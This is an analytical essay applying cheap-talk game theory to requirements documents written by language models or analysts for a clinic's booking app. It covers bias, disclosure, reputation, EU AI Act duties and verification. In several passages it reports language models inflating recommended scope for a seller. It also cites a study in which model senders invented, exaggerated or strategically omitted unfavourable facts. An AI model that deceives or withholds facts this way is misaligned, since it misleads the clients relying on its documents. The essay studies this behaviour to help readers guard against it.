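Suppose that a model writes the clinic's document in this style, with a bias of 0.12, and the owner believes it. If her clinic needs 0.60, she approves 0.72. Her error is always 0.12, so her loss is always b² = 0.0144. In the most informative equilibrium, her average loss is 0.0352. On average, then, she does better by believing a model that crudely exaggerates than she would if she and the author were both perfectly rational. At 0.60, however, her error would be smaller in the equilibrium, where she approves 0.63.

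| Bias | Reader believes ω + b | Most informative equilibrium | Reader ignores the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0833 |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 | 0.0833 |
| 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0263 | 0.0833 |
| 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Believing the document is worse than ignoring it only when b² exceeds 1/12, which means a bias above 0.289. The equilibrium is already babbling at that point, so belief beats the equilibrium at every smaller bias. These figures assume that the owner can approve a scope above 1. If she can't, her loss from exaggeration is slightly smaller. It is 0.0132 at a bias of 0.12, and belief is worse than ignoring the document only above a bias of about 0.33.

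The firm benefits even more from her belief, because it gets exactly the app it wants and loses nothing, while in the equilibrium it loses 0.0496. Owners who believe always overbuy, by 0.12 of the scale on average, whereas in the equilibrium their errors average out. A health authority that bought apps for a hundred clinics would therefore notice the excess in its budget.

If the owner knows the bias and the author's habit, she can subtract 0.12 and lose nothing. Her worst mistake would be to ignore the document because its author is biased. With an author like the models in this test, her loss would then be 0.0833, almost six times the loss from believing the document.

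### Authors that learn from the reader's response

Subtraction works only as long as the author doesn't react to it. Condorelli and Furlan's sender and receiver programs did react, because both learned from their payoffs. The state was one of six evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the programs played up to ten million rounds. The researchers ran a thousand simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and most ended at or very close to an equilibrium.

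The senders in these simulations became vague by grouping neighbouring states under one message, and they revealed less as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the outcome matched the most or second most informative equilibrium. With only six states, full honesty is an equilibrium for biases up to 0.1, but Condorelli and Furlan found that the programs reached it only when the bias was almost zero.

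How fast the reader learns can change this result. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a similar learning sender, but paired it with a reader who always knows the sender's current behaviour and responds perfectly. They proved that if the sender has any upward bias, its behaviour never settles down. In their simulations, the sender used a single message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, it revealed the state almost exactly, but it kept inflating its reports and the reader kept correcting for this. Both sides did better than in any Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

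For now, neither study applies to language models that write requirements, because a model doesn't normally change between one client's decision and the next client's document. But the firm that uses the model can change its instructions, and developers can train the next version on documents that clients approved. If they keep whatever led clients to buy the larger app, the model and the people who adjust it could together behave like the learning sender.

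A large buyer or an AI judge that sees thousands of documents might keep up with the inflation, as Calvano and colleagues assume their reader does. The clinic's owner can't, because she buys only one app. Her loss is the square of the gap between the inflation in her document and the amount she subtracts. If authors now add 0.20 and she still subtracts 0.12, she loses 0.0064, far less than she would lose by ignoring the document.

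## What changes when the author is unknown

The owner can correct for an author's bias only if she knows whose bias it is. Crawford and Sobel assume that she does, but a software firm may not tell her whether an analyst or a language model wrote her document, and readers who try to tell which did so do little better than chance. Not knowing can hurt her only if analysts and models differ in bias or accuracy.

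### What it costs not to know

Suppose that every author states the proper scope plus its own bias, as language models mostly did in the Crawford–Sobel game. Analysts have a bias of 0, models have a bias of 0.12, and a share λ of documents comes from models. An owner who can't tell them apart does best to subtract the average bias, 0.12λ. She then approves 0.12(1 − λ) too much when a model wrote the document and 0.12λ too little when an analyst did. Squaring and averaging these errors gives

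loss = λ(1 − λ)(difference in bias)².

With equal shares, this is 0.0036. The formula does not hold at the ends of the scale, where a stated scope below 0.12 can come only from an analyst and one above 1 only from a model. The average over the whole scale is therefore slightly lower, at 0.0032.

This loss of 0.0036 is small, about a quarter of the reader's loss from a known bias of 0.04 in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. She doesn't need to know how common AI authors are, because if she subtracts 0.06 from every document, she is wrong by exactly 0.06 each time. But the loss grows with the square of the difference between the two biases, so biases of 0 and 0.30 would raise it to 0.0225. Her guess about authorship would barely reduce any of these losses. A detector as accurate as the best current models would cut the loss of 0.0036 to about 0.0002.

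Authors can also differ in accuracy. Suppose neither kind is biased, but analysts misread 5% of clinics and models misread 25%. An author who misreads a clinic reports a random scope. If the owner knows who wrote each document, she can rely more on the analysts' figures and less on the models'. If each kind writes half the documents, this lowers her loss only from 0.0231 to 0.0223. (The gain is the formula above with error rates in place of biases, divided by 12.) Knowing the author is worth more if it changes what she does next, such as taking every AI-written document to her receptionist before approving it.

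### An author who always recommends the feature

Many requirements are yes-or-no questions. Suppose that a clinic needs a certain feature with probability 1/2. Honest authors report the truth, but a share λ of authors always write "needed". The owner then reads "needed" in every case where the clinic needs the feature, and in a share λ of the cases where it doesn't. Her belief after reading it is

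(1/2)/(1/2 + λ/2) = 1/(1 + λ).

If half of all authors always write "needed", this is 67%. "Not needed" is fully credible, because only an honest author would write it.

To measure her loss, let the state be 1 if she needs the feature and 0 if she doesn't, and let her action be the share of its cost that she sets aside. Her best choice is a share equal to the probability she assigns to needing the feature. Her average loss is then λ/(2(1 + λ)), or 0.167 at λ = 1/2. With a truthful label on each document, she loses nothing when the author is honest and 0.25 when it isn't, so her average loss falls to 0.125.

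If she must simply approve or refuse the feature, the value of the label depends on how sure she needs to be:

- If 50% is enough, she gains nothing. Without labels she approves every recommended feature. With them, her belief about a feature recommended by the uninformative authors is exactly 50%, so approving and refusing are equally good.
- If she needs 60%, she approves every recommended feature without labels, but with them she can reject the worthless recommendations.
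- If she needs 75%, she refuses everything without labels, including features that an honest analyst correctly recommends. With labels she can approve those.

In the last case, the honest analyst loses a sale because of what other authors write. He would like to tell readers that a person wrote his requirements, but that claim is also cheap talk.

*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) found the same asymmetry between good and bad news in a model where investors don't know a financial analyst's motives. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investors' can credibly convey bad news about a stock, but he can never credibly convey good news, because an analyst who wants to push up the price would send the same message.

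Morgan and Stocken also found that any doubt about motives rules out full honesty, even from advisers who have no wish to mislead. In the first example, suppose the owner subtracts 0.06 from every document. If an unbiased analyst sees a proper scope of 0.60 and reports it honestly, she approves only 0.54, so he has to write 0.66 to get the right app built. Once analysts do this, 0.06 is no longer the right amount to subtract. In Morgan and Stocken's equilibria, analysts use a few broad categories, much like the "buy", "hold" and "sell" of real brokers. Requirements documents often rank features in a similar way, as "must have", "should have" and "could have".

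### When a label makes advice worse

A label can change both what authors write and how the owner reads it. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) compared a rule that reveals an adviser's bias with one that leaves it hidden, and found that in many cases both the adviser and the decision-maker do better when the bias stays hidden.

The effect is easiest to see when authors are biased in opposite directions. Suppose half of all documents come from analysts on fixed-price contracts, who want a scope 0.12 below the proper one, and half from models instructed to favour a scope 0.12 above it. The owner receives an unlabelled document requesting a scope of 0.60. If each author requests its preferred scope, the proper scope is equally likely to be 0.72 or 0.48. The average is 0.60, so the owner approves 0.60. The author gets the scope it requested and has no reason to exaggerate.

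The arrangement fails only near the ends of the scale. A request below 0.12 could come only from an analyst, and the owner would correct it upwards, so analysts who want less than 0.12 all ask for 0.12. Similarly, models' requests are capped at 0.88. With these limits, the arrangement is an equilibrium. The owner's loss is 0.0121 and the authors' average loss is 0.0046.

If each document carries a truthful label, the owner knows which way to correct for the author's bias, and the Crawford–Sobel model applies again, with a known bias of 0.12. Even in the best equilibrium, her loss rises to 0.0352 and the authors' to 0.0496.

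Labelling documents by author does less harm, or some good, when one kind of author is unbiased. Suppose the analyst has a bias of 0 and the AI model has a bias of 0.12. An owner who reads unlabelled documents corrects for a bias between the two. The AI model can then be more precise than if she corrected for its full bias, but the analyst can no longer report the exact scope and be believed. The table compares these cases, assuming that each kind of author writes half the documents and that the equilibrium is the best one for the owner.

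| Biases | How authors behave | Owner's loss without labels | Owner's loss with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.12 | Always state the scope plus their bias | 0.0032 | 0 |
| −0.12 and 0.12 | Always state the scope plus their bias | 0.0109 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.12 | Adjust to how the owner reads them | about 0.019 | 0.0176 |
| −0.12 and 0.12 | Adjust to how the owner reads them | 0.0121 | 0.0352 |

Labels can therefore hurt the owner only if authors adjust to them. The first two rows probably fit language models better. A firm that rewrites its model's instructions after seeing what clients approve would be closer to the last two.

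Li (2003), in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, found that when the reader doesn't know the direction of the author's bias, disclosing it never benefits the reader or the author. The reader also does better when the two possible directions are closer to equally likely. A clinic that hears only from authors who want larger apps doesn't get this benefit.

Disclosure can also backfire when authors can't lie. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, studied an adviser who may or may not have evidence, and who can withhold it but not falsify it. An owner who doesn't know which way the adviser leans treats silence as neutral and approves 0.5. If she knows that it wants a larger app, she suspects a silent adviser of hiding evidence for a smaller one and approves less, which is a mistake whenever the adviser had no evidence. They found that disclosure hurts the decision-maker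 when the bias is small and the adviser is unlikely to be informed, and helps her otherwise. With biases of 0.12 in either direction and an adviser who has evidence half the time, disclosure raises her loss only from 0.0440 to 0.0444.

The owner might ask the author about its bias before it starts work. According to *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024), a lone adviser can't answer credibly. One with a large bias would pretend to have a small one, because the owner would then correct its figures less. She could reward an adviser for admitting a large bias by listening to more detailed reports from it, but advisers with a small bias would start to claim a large one before the reward was big enough to make the more biased ones admit theirs. When two advisers compete for the job, however, their claims also affect who gets hired, and under some conditions both tell the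 truth about their bias.

### How people respond to disclosure

In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested hidden incentives on 80 students, half playing consultants and half playing clients. In each round, the consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to the client and which was worth nothing. The consultant recommended one, and the client chose A, B or a private alternative of known value. If the client took the alternative, the consultant earned nothing.

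Unbiased consultants earned $8 from either project, and biased ones earned $10 from A and $5 from B. The table shows how often consultants recommended the wrong project.

| What the client knew | Consultant | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant was unbiased | Unbiased | 11% | 10% |
| Consultant was biased towards A | Biased | 41% | 13% |
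| Consultant had a 50% chance of being biased | Biased | 56% | 19% |
| Consultant had a 50% chance of being biased | Unbiased | 13% | 51% |

The last row is the most worrying for the clinic. Clients were suspicious of recommendations for A, so unbiased consultants learned to recommend B even when A was better. Similarly, an analyst who expects the owner to distrust video calls as typical AI padding might recommend text reminders to a clinic that needs video. The clients didn't seem to anticipate this. When incentives were hidden, they accepted 72% of recommendations for B, but accepting 66% would have been best given how often consultants lied.

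The evidence comes from only four sessions, and every group played the treatments in the same order. Biased consultants may have lied more in the hidden treatment partly because they had just practised lying in the open one. The change among unbiased consultants is harder to explain by practice, since it went in the opposite direction.

In other experiments, disclosure made advice worse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises one in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from a better-informed adviser. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when the estimator knew about this incentive. Estimators who knew didn't subtract enough to make up for the exaggeration, so they earned less than those who didn't know. A similar experiment with house prices had the same result.

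Loewenstein and his co-authors suggest two reasons why disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate. Some expect people to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, and some feel that a warning entitles them to mislead. A smaller group held back after disclosure because they thought obvious exaggeration would make people ignore them.

These results conflict with Chung and Harbaugh's, where known bias led to less lying than hidden bias. The difference may be due to how strongly readers discounted the advice. Chung and Harbaugh's clients accepted only 45% of recommendations for A when they knew the consultant was biased, although accepting 68% would have been best. An adviser gains less by exaggerating to readers this wary than to the coin-jar estimators.

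Disclosure can also put pressure on the reader. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers could win a prize only if people chose the worse of two dice. When advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people complied if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel more awkward about refusing it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report the same effects in *The Burden of Disclosure*. The pressure to comply was weaker when an outside source disclosed the conflict, when people decided in private, and when they had time to think.

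All these advisers were human. The owner probably wouldn't worry about insulting a language model, and a model can exaggerate without an excuse. But she might find it awkward to refuse the video feature in front of the account manager who has just explained that the firm earns more from it. She might avoid this by reading the document at home and learning about the firm's incentives from someone else. She wouldn't learn about those incentives from a label that only names a model as the author.

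### Reputation

An owner who can't see an author's motives might judge the author by its record. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an adviser with uncertain motives becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, however, the adviser benefits from exploiting this reputation.

In the yes-or-no example, only honest authors write "not needed", so a single such message proves that its author is honest. It no longer proves this once the author expects to advise the owner again. A firm that would make 1,000 from text reminders and 10,000 from video calls could admit that the owner doesn't need the reminders, then use the trust it has earned to sell her the video calls. Honest advice about cheap features is therefore weak evidence that an author will be honest about an expensive one.

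Reputation can also distort advice from an author that doesn't care how big the app is. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied experts who want only to look well informed to a reader who later learns the truth and judges them by it. Such experts typically don't report everything they know, because an unusual report is more likely to look like a mistake.

Suppose 80% of clinics need text reminders and an analyst's interviews give the right answer 70% of the time. If the interviews at one clinic indicate that reminders aren't needed, there is still a 63% chance (0.24 out of 0.38) that they are. An analyst who wants to look right will therefore write "needed". He would write the same if the interviews had indicated a need, so the owner learns nothing from his report. In this simple case, he can report honestly only if between 30% and 70% of clinics need the feature.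 Outside that range, what clinics usually need outweighs what he found at this one. A developer who rewarded a model only for features that clients turned out to use would give it the same incentive to describe the typical booking app.

Reputation also depends on the author staying the same. A developer can update a model, or a firm can switch to a cheaper one or change its instructions, without the owner noticing. Suppose that half of all authors are honest and the other half always write "needed", and that her firm's author has proved honest. Before each new project, there is a 10% chance that the firm has replaced it with one picked at random. On the next project, an owner who reads "needed" is 95% sure that the feature is needed. If five projects pass before she can check another result, that falls to 83%, and it would eventually fall to 67%, as if she had no record of the author. This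 could easily happen with software features, since she may need a year to find out whether patients use video calls, and by then a different model may be writing her documents.

Even a visible change is hard to interpret. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) describes a dilemma for experts who advise the public: people distrust consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of ignorance. If the firm's model recommended video calls last year and doesn't now, the owner may conclude that the earlier advice was poorly informed. But the advice may have changed because the firm now uses a different model with a different bias.

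She has more reason to trust the firm than the model, because the firm lasts from one project to the next, chooses the model and loses her business if the app is bad. Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, and that it can make the conflict of interest worse. But competition gives the firm a reason to avoid only the faults its clients eventually discover, and they may not discover that the app protects patient records poorly.

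A model could also earn a reputation faster than any analyst, because thousands of firms may use the same version. If their clients pooled their results, they could learn the model's tendencies within weeks. But each document would have to identify the model's exact version and the firm's instructions to it, since one brand name can refer to many different authors.

### What European law requires

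The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act don't seem to require a software firm to label a private requirements document written by AI, though the owner may expect them to. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on them in July.

The Act requires companies that use AI, which it calls deployers, to disclose AI authorship only for certain text. The European Commission says the duty covers publications on matters of public interest that had no human review or editorial control, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood describes it as covering text published to inform the public. A specification that a firm sends to one clinic is neither published nor meant for the public. If a health authority published an AI-written specification for a new patient system, that text might come closer to being covered, but human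 review could exempt it.

Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content so that others can detect it. Under the Commission's guidelines, this duty covers partly AI-generated text but not standard editing such as spelling correction. It applies whether or not the text is published, so a model's draft of the clinic's document could carry a mark. However, systems that were already on the market follow separate timing. The owner would also need a tool that reads the mark, and the mark would have to survive when an analyst copies or rewrites the draft.

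Providers must also make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. If a chatbot interviews the owner about her clinic, she should learn that it is a chatbot. If an analyst interviews her and then has a model write the document, Article 50 doesn't appear to give her a right to know that a model wrote it. She could ask for a contract that requires the firm to disclose this, along with the model's version and any instructions that favour the firm's own modules.

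## What can make a document more than cheap talk

The owner may never learn who wrote her document or what the author stood to gain. She can still look for anything in it that an author who knew little about her clinic, or who wanted to mislead her, would have struggled to write. Careful, detailed writing used to be hard for such an author to produce.

### The lost evidence of effort

Suppose the owner will pay an extra 1,500 for a document that shows close knowledge of her clinic. An analyst who has spent an afternoon at the reception desk can write one in a day, which costs the firm 500. An analyst who has seen only the brief would need most of a week to produce equally convincing detail, which costs 2,000. The firm gains by sending such a document only if its analyst has made enquiries, so the document is a costly signal in Spence's sense. A language model can produce the same kind of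 detail from the brief for a few cents. Firms that made no enquiries now gain by sending a detailed document too, so the owner can no longer tell from the detail whether the firm she hired made enquiries.

Careful writing was a signal only because it cost some firms more than others. If it had cost every firm 500, the owner would have learned nothing from it, even before language models.

The closest evidence comes from a market where clients hire people to write software. Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the particular job, and used the site's click records to measure how long applicants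 spent on each proposal.

| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation better score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Did a better score predict a job finished with five stars? | Yes | No |

Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for applicants who tailored their proposals, while clear English and a professional tone had no detectable effect on their choices. Tailoring took time, and applicants who spent more time did better work once hired. Applicants who later used the site's own AI writing tool scored 11.88 on average, and among them those who spent longer scored lower. Applicants who spent more time were still more likely to get a good result, but employers couldn't see how long they had spent and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Proposal scores varied more than before,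 but employers could no longer learn much from the differences.

To estimate what this could do to hiring, Galdin and Silbert used their data from before ChatGPT to simulate the same market without any written signals. The most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14% more. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. Employers as a group lost nothing in the simulation, because a fall in wages of about 5% made up for the weaker workers.

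AI doesn't have to make writing less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model an evaluator who reads a pitch and tries to judge its author's expertise. The quality of the pitch is

signal = effort + expertise + G × boost + noise,

where G is 1 if authors can use AI and 0 if they can't, and the boost is how much AI improves a particular author's pitch. In equilibrium everyone puts in the same effort, so the evaluator can subtract it. She can't subtract the boost, because she doesn't know how large it was for this author. The result depends on the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive if AI helps experts more. The table works this out for one case, in which expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2.

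| Who gains more from AI | Covariance | Evaluator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | – | 0.50 |
| Non-experts | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.75 |
| Experts, somewhat | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Experts, much more | 1 | 0.33 |

AI makes the evaluator more accurate here only if the covariance is above 0.62. Helping experts slightly more than non-experts isn't enough, because the uneven boost also adds variation that she can't explain. In principle, AI could also make her more accurate by helping non-experts so much more than experts that a poor pitch would be a sign of expertise, but Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely.

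Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications and business pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first unaided and then with ChatGPT. The 801 evaluators knew which pitches involved ChatGPT and estimated the chance that the writer had experience in the field. Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT made screening 4–9% less accurate, using measures on a logarithmic scale. The average squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, a change that could be due to chance. Half the pitches came from writers with experience in the field, so an evaluator who always answered "50%" would have had an error of 0.25. Even the unaided pitches were therefore poor evidence of experience, at least as these evaluators read them.

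Among authors from countries where English isn't a main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and screening became more accurate. Something similar could happen with requirements if a model turned an analyst's rough interview notes into clear stories but couldn't do much for an analyst who had none. A model that fills out any brief with plausible detail has the opposite effect.

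Both studies are about how well a text reveals its author's ability, while the owner wants to know whether the requirements are right. An employer uses a cover letter only as evidence, but a requirements document is part of what the owner is paying for, and she benefits from a good one however little effort it took. The proposals on Freelancer.com also took only about a minute and a half each, so they are weak evidence about documents that take an analyst days. The studies do apply to requirements in one way, because detail is now a weaker sign that the author made enquiries. A story about carers once suggested that somebody had asked at the reception desk, and now it may only reflect a model's training on many booking apps.

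Clients might respond by expecting more of a document. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows in theory how this can waste effort. Suppose being thought able is worth 1,000 to an author, and a page costs a weak author 20 and an able one 10. A 50-page document is just long enough to deter the weak author, and it costs the able one 500. If AI cuts the cost of a page to 5 for the weak author and 4 for the able one, the document must be 200 pages long, which costs the able author 800. The client can still tell the two apart but has four times as much to read.

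### Content the reader can check

Detail becomes useful again if the owner can check it. An acceptance test states how to tell whether a finished feature works. For the carer story, someone logs in as a carer, books for two relatives, and checks that both appointments appear under the right names. The test specifies what the owner is buying and makes a failure easy to prove. It doesn't show that her clinic needs the feature, since a test for video calls is just as easy to write and pass.

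A prototype comes closer to answering that question. The receptionist might try a mock-up and find, before anyone has built the app, that there is no way to book for somebody's mother. But a prototype can also mislead, because patients who enjoy trying a video call in the waiting room may never make one from home.

The author can also link each requirement to the client's own words, as Sivakumar and colleagues' system does with interview transcripts. The online-booking story would link to the brief and the carer story to an interview with the receptionist. The video story would have no link, so the owner would know that the author added it. She can check in seconds whether a quotation is real and supports the story. But a link proves only that somebody said the quoted words, and a need that nobody mentioned can't be linked to anything.

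All these checks apply to what the document contains, so an author who wants to mislead the owner has a reason to leave things out rather than make false claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) reports this in a game between language models. The sender knew the values of 12 or 24 attributes of something such as a used car and wanted the receiver to overrate some of them. The receiver could check only half the attributes and could make only a few checks. If a reliable check exposed a false claim, the sender lost its whole reward for that round.

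Mahmud and colleagues also changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. Under cheap talk, where claims are unchecked and cost nothing to make, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender made almost no false claims about checkable attributes, but it mentioned mainly the favourable ones. The receiver's estimates were still best under this rule and worst under cheap talk. One pair of models is limited evidence, and stronger models may play differently, but the pattern is what theory predicts.

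A software firm could do the same without writing anything false. If it wants to sell video calls, it can leave out the phone log showing that only three patients asked for one. If it has a fixed-price contract, it can leave out cancellations. The receiver in the game could see which attributes the sender had skipped because it had a list of them all, but the owner has no such list. She could make one by setting the headings herself and requiring an entry under each: who books, who cancels, who can't use an app, what evidence there is that patients want each feature. She could then see any blank and treat it as a bad sign. She can't write a heading for a need she has never thought of, so she should draw up the list with her receptionist.

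### Penalties for misstatement

Cheap talk models assume that the author faces no penalty for a false claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) drops that assumption and keeps the rest of Crawford and Sobel's game. A firm that claims a scope of m when the proper scope is ω pays a penalty of k(m − ω)². When k = 0, this is cheap talk. When k = 1, a misstatement hurts the firm as much as an app that misses the firm's ideal by the same distance.

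The penalty doesn't stop the firm from exaggerating. With a bias of 0.12 and k = 1, a firm that sees a proper scope of 0.60 claims 0.72, and the owner, who expects this, approves 0.60. The firm pays a penalty and gains nothing by it. But if it told the truth to avoid the penalty, the owner would take its claim of 0.60 to mean 0.48. The language models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' test made almost exactly the claims this firm would make, though they faced no penalty.

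Near the top of the scale, firms run out of room to exaggerate, so those that see a scope above 0.83 all claim 1, and the owner approves the midpoint of that range. Her loss is about 0.0004, compared with 0.0352 under cheap talk. A penalty helps even more when the bias is too large for cheap talk to carry any information. With a bias of 0.3 and k = 1, she learns every scope below 0.60 exactly, and her loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0054. In general, Kartik finds that the firm's claims carry some information whenever b is less than k + 1/4, while under cheap talk they do so only when b is less than 1/4.

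Penalties also affect whether the owner should let the firm choose the scope. Under cheap talk, she does better to let it choose whenever it could tell her anything at all. Kartik's calculations show that once k reaches 1/4, she does better to read the document and choose the scope herself, whatever the bias.

For the clinic, a penalty could be a refund if patients hardly use a feature, or unpaid rework if the firm misdescribed what the clinic does. The firm has to bear the penalty because a language model can't pay it. Someone must also be able to find out later whether the document was right. That is possible for video calls, but it may never be possible for the quality of the app's record-keeping.

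A penalty based on results punishes honest mistakes as well as lies. A firm that fears the penalty may make vague claims, such as that patients "may find video calls useful", which nobody can prove false. Kartik extends his model to vague claims, assuming that the sender always wants the receiver to believe the state is as high as possible. The penalty still works if the receiver treats each vague claim as the lowest value it allows. An owner who reads that her clinic needs "between two and eight reports" should therefore plan for two until the firm commits to a number. If she also penalises omissions, she gives the firm a reason to list everything, as the analyst who feared blame did.

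### A second author

The owner could also commission a second document. She would learn less about the carers from it if its author could have made the same mistake as the first author. One document with the carer story raised her estimate that the clinic needs it from 50% to 75%, assuming authors include the story for 90% of the clinics that need it and 30% of those that don't. If a second author worked independently and also included it, her estimate should rise to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09), or 90%.

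If the second document comes from another copy of the same model with the same brief, and the copy always repeats the first, she should stay at 75%. If it repeats the first half the time and otherwise works independently, she should go to 81%. Copies share their training and usually the firm's instructions. The healthcare study described earlier found very similar requirements from run to run, so the value for a real model may be nearer to 75% than to 90%. Models from two different developers would probably make more varied mistakes, but their requirements would still be guesses if neither had information from the receptionist. The owner would therefore learn more from an author with new information than from one with a different style.

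A second author can also limit the effect of bias, even if both authors have the same bias toward a larger app. Suppose two firms each have a bias of 0.04, both know the proper scope, and neither sees the other's document. The owner announces that she will approve the smaller of the two scopes. If the other firm truthfully reports 0.60, a firm gains nothing by claiming 0.64, because the owner will approve 0.60 anyway. Claiming less than 0.60 would get it a smaller app, which it doesn't want. So both firms telling the truth is an equilibrium.

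This works only if the two authors act separately and know the facts. Two copies of a model that always adds 0.12 would both write 0.72, and the smaller figure would still be 0.12 too high. If either firm makes an honest mistake about the clinic and reports too little, the owner approves too little.

It also matters whether the second author sees the first document. In 2001, the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this case using a model in which experts know the state exactly and speak in turn. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker does no better with the two of them than with the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, she always gains by consulting both. The clinic's owner would therefore gain less from a review by a second firm that also wants to build the app than from one by an adviser who earns a share of whatever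 she saves. She could instruct a language model to argue for a smaller app at almost no cost. Its argument might expose weak reasons for the video story, but it wouldn't show whether her patients want video calls.

When a decision has several parts, the owner can trust different authors on different parts. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, trace this idea to a 2002 paper by Marco Battaglini, in which each expert gains influence over the matters on which they and the decision-maker agree. Suppose the app firm wants too many booking features but has no stake in how much record-keeping the clinic needs, while a security consultant wants too much record-keeping but has no stake in booking. If the owner asks the firm only about record-keeping and the consultant only about booking, neither has a reason to lie, however strong their other biases are. But each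 has to know the other's subject, and a security consultant who knows how patients book appointments may be hard to find.

### Rankings instead of amounts

One author may be enough if the owner asks which features her clinic needs most instead of how much it needs. Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh studied such comparisons between issues in a 2007 paper, and in a 2010 paper they showed how a sender's reasons to exaggerate on different issues can balance out.

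Take three features of the clinic's app: video calls, text reminders and accounts for carers. Let the clinic's need for each be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and the three needs independent. The firm wants the owner to spend b more than she should on every feature. She asks the firm only to rank the features by need. On average, the largest of the three needs is 0.75, the middle one 0.5 and the smallest 0.25, so she approves those amounts in the order the firm gives.

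The firm can't increase the total this way, because the three amounts add up to 1.5 in any order. It can only choose which feature gets which amount. Its loss is smallest when the largest amount goes to the greatest need, so it ranks the features honestly. This is true for any size of b, so even a firm with a bias of 0.3, which could tell her nothing about a single amount, can give her an honest ranking.

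With n features, the owner's average loss per feature is 1/(6(n + 1)). With one feature there is nothing to rank, so her loss is 0.0833, the same as under babbling. It falls to 0.0417 with three features and 0.0079 with twenty. If she instead asked a firm with a bias of 0.04 about each feature separately, she would lose 0.0132 per feature in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium, which is more than she loses with a ranking of twenty. She may therefore learn a lot from how an author ranks a long list of requirements, even if she couldn't trust the author's figures.

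The ranking is honest only if the firm gains equally from every feature. Suppose its bias is 0.12 larger for video calls than for text reminders. It will then wrongly put video first when the clinic needs reminders more, but by less than 0.12, which happens in 11% of clinics. The owner could reduce the problem by asking the firm to rank pieces of work on which it earns about the same. She should also insist on a strict order. If the firm can label any number of stories "must have", it can label them all that way, and the labels become cheap talk. Limiting it to five "must haves" prevents this.

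A ranking also doesn't show whether the feature in first place is worth building, and it can't include carers if nobody has put them on the list. The owner bases the amounts she approves on what she knows about clinics in general, so if hers is unusual and needs almost nothing, she will still approve 1.5 in total.

The clinic's owner can't always choose which comparison she gets, even from an author who agrees with her about what is best. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a firm's owner who must set budgets for two products but has time for only one figure. Her manager wants both budgets to be right, but cares most about errors in the total. He can credibly report the ideal total, or the ideal difference between the two budgets. He can't credibly report the ideal budget for the first product alone, because he would inflate it whenever the second product needed more money. Which figures he can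 credibly report depends on his priorities, not the owner's. Similarly, if the clinic's owner reads only a short summary, an author who cares most about the total cost may not be able to give her a reliable figure for booking alone, even if booking is all she cares about.

### What checking costs

Checking takes time and money, and people seem willing to pay for more of it when they know that an author had access to AI. Evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments were willing to pay an average of $39 for a background check or market study when pitches involved ChatGPT, and $37 otherwise.

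A check is worth making if it costs less than the mistake it could prevent, multiplied by the chance that it prevents it. Checking the carer story takes one question to the receptionist, so the owner should always ask. If a survey of patients costs 500 and an unwanted video feature would waste 12,500, the survey is worth running if there is more than a 4% chance that it will stop her from building the feature. A cheap feature that a developer can easily remove may not be worth checking.

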